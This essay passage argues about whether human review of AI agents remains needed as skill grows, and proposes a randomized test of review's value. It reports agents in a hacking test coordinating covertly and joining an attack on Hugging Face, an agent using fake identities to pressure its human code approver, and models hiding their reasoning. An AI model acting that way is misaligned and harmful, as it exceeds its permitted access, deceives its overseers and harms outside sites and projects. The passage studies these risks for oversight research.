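Mollick describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had removed the usual safeguards and isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks it set were impossible. The agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of answers. Less capable agents would probably have got stuck much earlier. OpenAI had not set up any of the agents in the test to ask a person for help.

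An agent can also pressure the person who is supposed to check it. In a stress test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project. A person had to approve the code, so the agent created fake identities to argue for it. The safeguard depended on that person not being fooled. No harm resulted, and the institute doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people it contacted were real.

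For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

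OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed the employees' doubts in its reply, but it is hard to judge how widespread or well founded those doubts are because the employees are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models.

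Other reports also suggest that more capable agents still need people. Fortune reported in September that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said developers can push their models to behave better but can't yet align them dependably. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A weaker model would not have required that decision, which was far larger than any a user makes at an approval gate.

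A calculation with invented numbers shows why skill and trustworthiness must be measured separately. Suppose 5% of the workshop agent's acts are honest mistakes that cost €50 each. Another 0.1% are *misaligned*, meaning they serve an aim other than the owner's, and cost €5,000 each. The owner reviews every act and catches half of each kind.

| | Expected loss per act without review | Loss that her review prevents | Loss that remains |
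|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agent | €7.50 | €3.75 | €3.75 |
| Ten times fewer mistakes | €5.25 | €2.63 | €2.63 |
| Ten times fewer mistakes, and she catches only a tenth of misaligned acts | €5.25 | €0.63 | €4.63 |

In the last row, the agent is better at its work and better at making misaligned acts look normal. The owner's review is worth much less than before, yet she loses more per act than with the clumsier agent. She needs protection that doesn't rely on her noticing anything, such as a spending limit that the agent can't change. Someone who measured only the value of her review would wrongly conclude that the agent needed her less.

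One of the researchers Mills interviewed expects something like this, saying that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". But alignment may improve along with skill, in which case misaligned acts would become rarer too. The table assumes they won't become rarer, and current evidence isn't enough to tell how their frequency will change.

### A test that could settle part of the dispute

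Anthropic's figures come from people who changed their tasks, habits and models at the same time. A better test would give successive models the same tasks with the same stakes, tools and spending limits. Researchers would randomly assign each task to run with or without human review. The reviewers would need to know the business and have enough time to review the work properly.

The researchers would add up the losses in each group, including the good acts that reviewers blocked and the cost of their time. The difference is what review gains. The three views predict different results as the models improve:

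| View | What happens to the gain from review |
|---|---|
| The need shrinks with skill | It falls to zero and may then become negative |
| The need remains | It stays well above zero, because a few errors are still very harmful |
| The need moves to larger decisions | It disappears for routine acts and remains for goals and major commitments |

A second part of the test should let people choose their own tasks, as they do in real life, and count how many decisions they make. Review might stop improving results on the fixed tasks, while people's total workload might still grow because they give the agents more and harder work.

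The tasks would have to include chances to score higher by doing something the principal wouldn't want. Even then, a model that can hide its reasoning from monitors might also behave better during a test than afterwards. If the results favoured no review, they would settle only whether reviewers reduce losses. The workshop owner could still refuse to let an agent borrow in her name, even if it rarely made a bad deal.

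The test also requires more tasks as agents improve. Researchers need about 2,300 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that review cuts failures from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 23,500 to detect a cut from 0.2% to 0.1%. Few firms could run that many on their own, so developers would have to pool their records or pay an independent evaluator to run the test.
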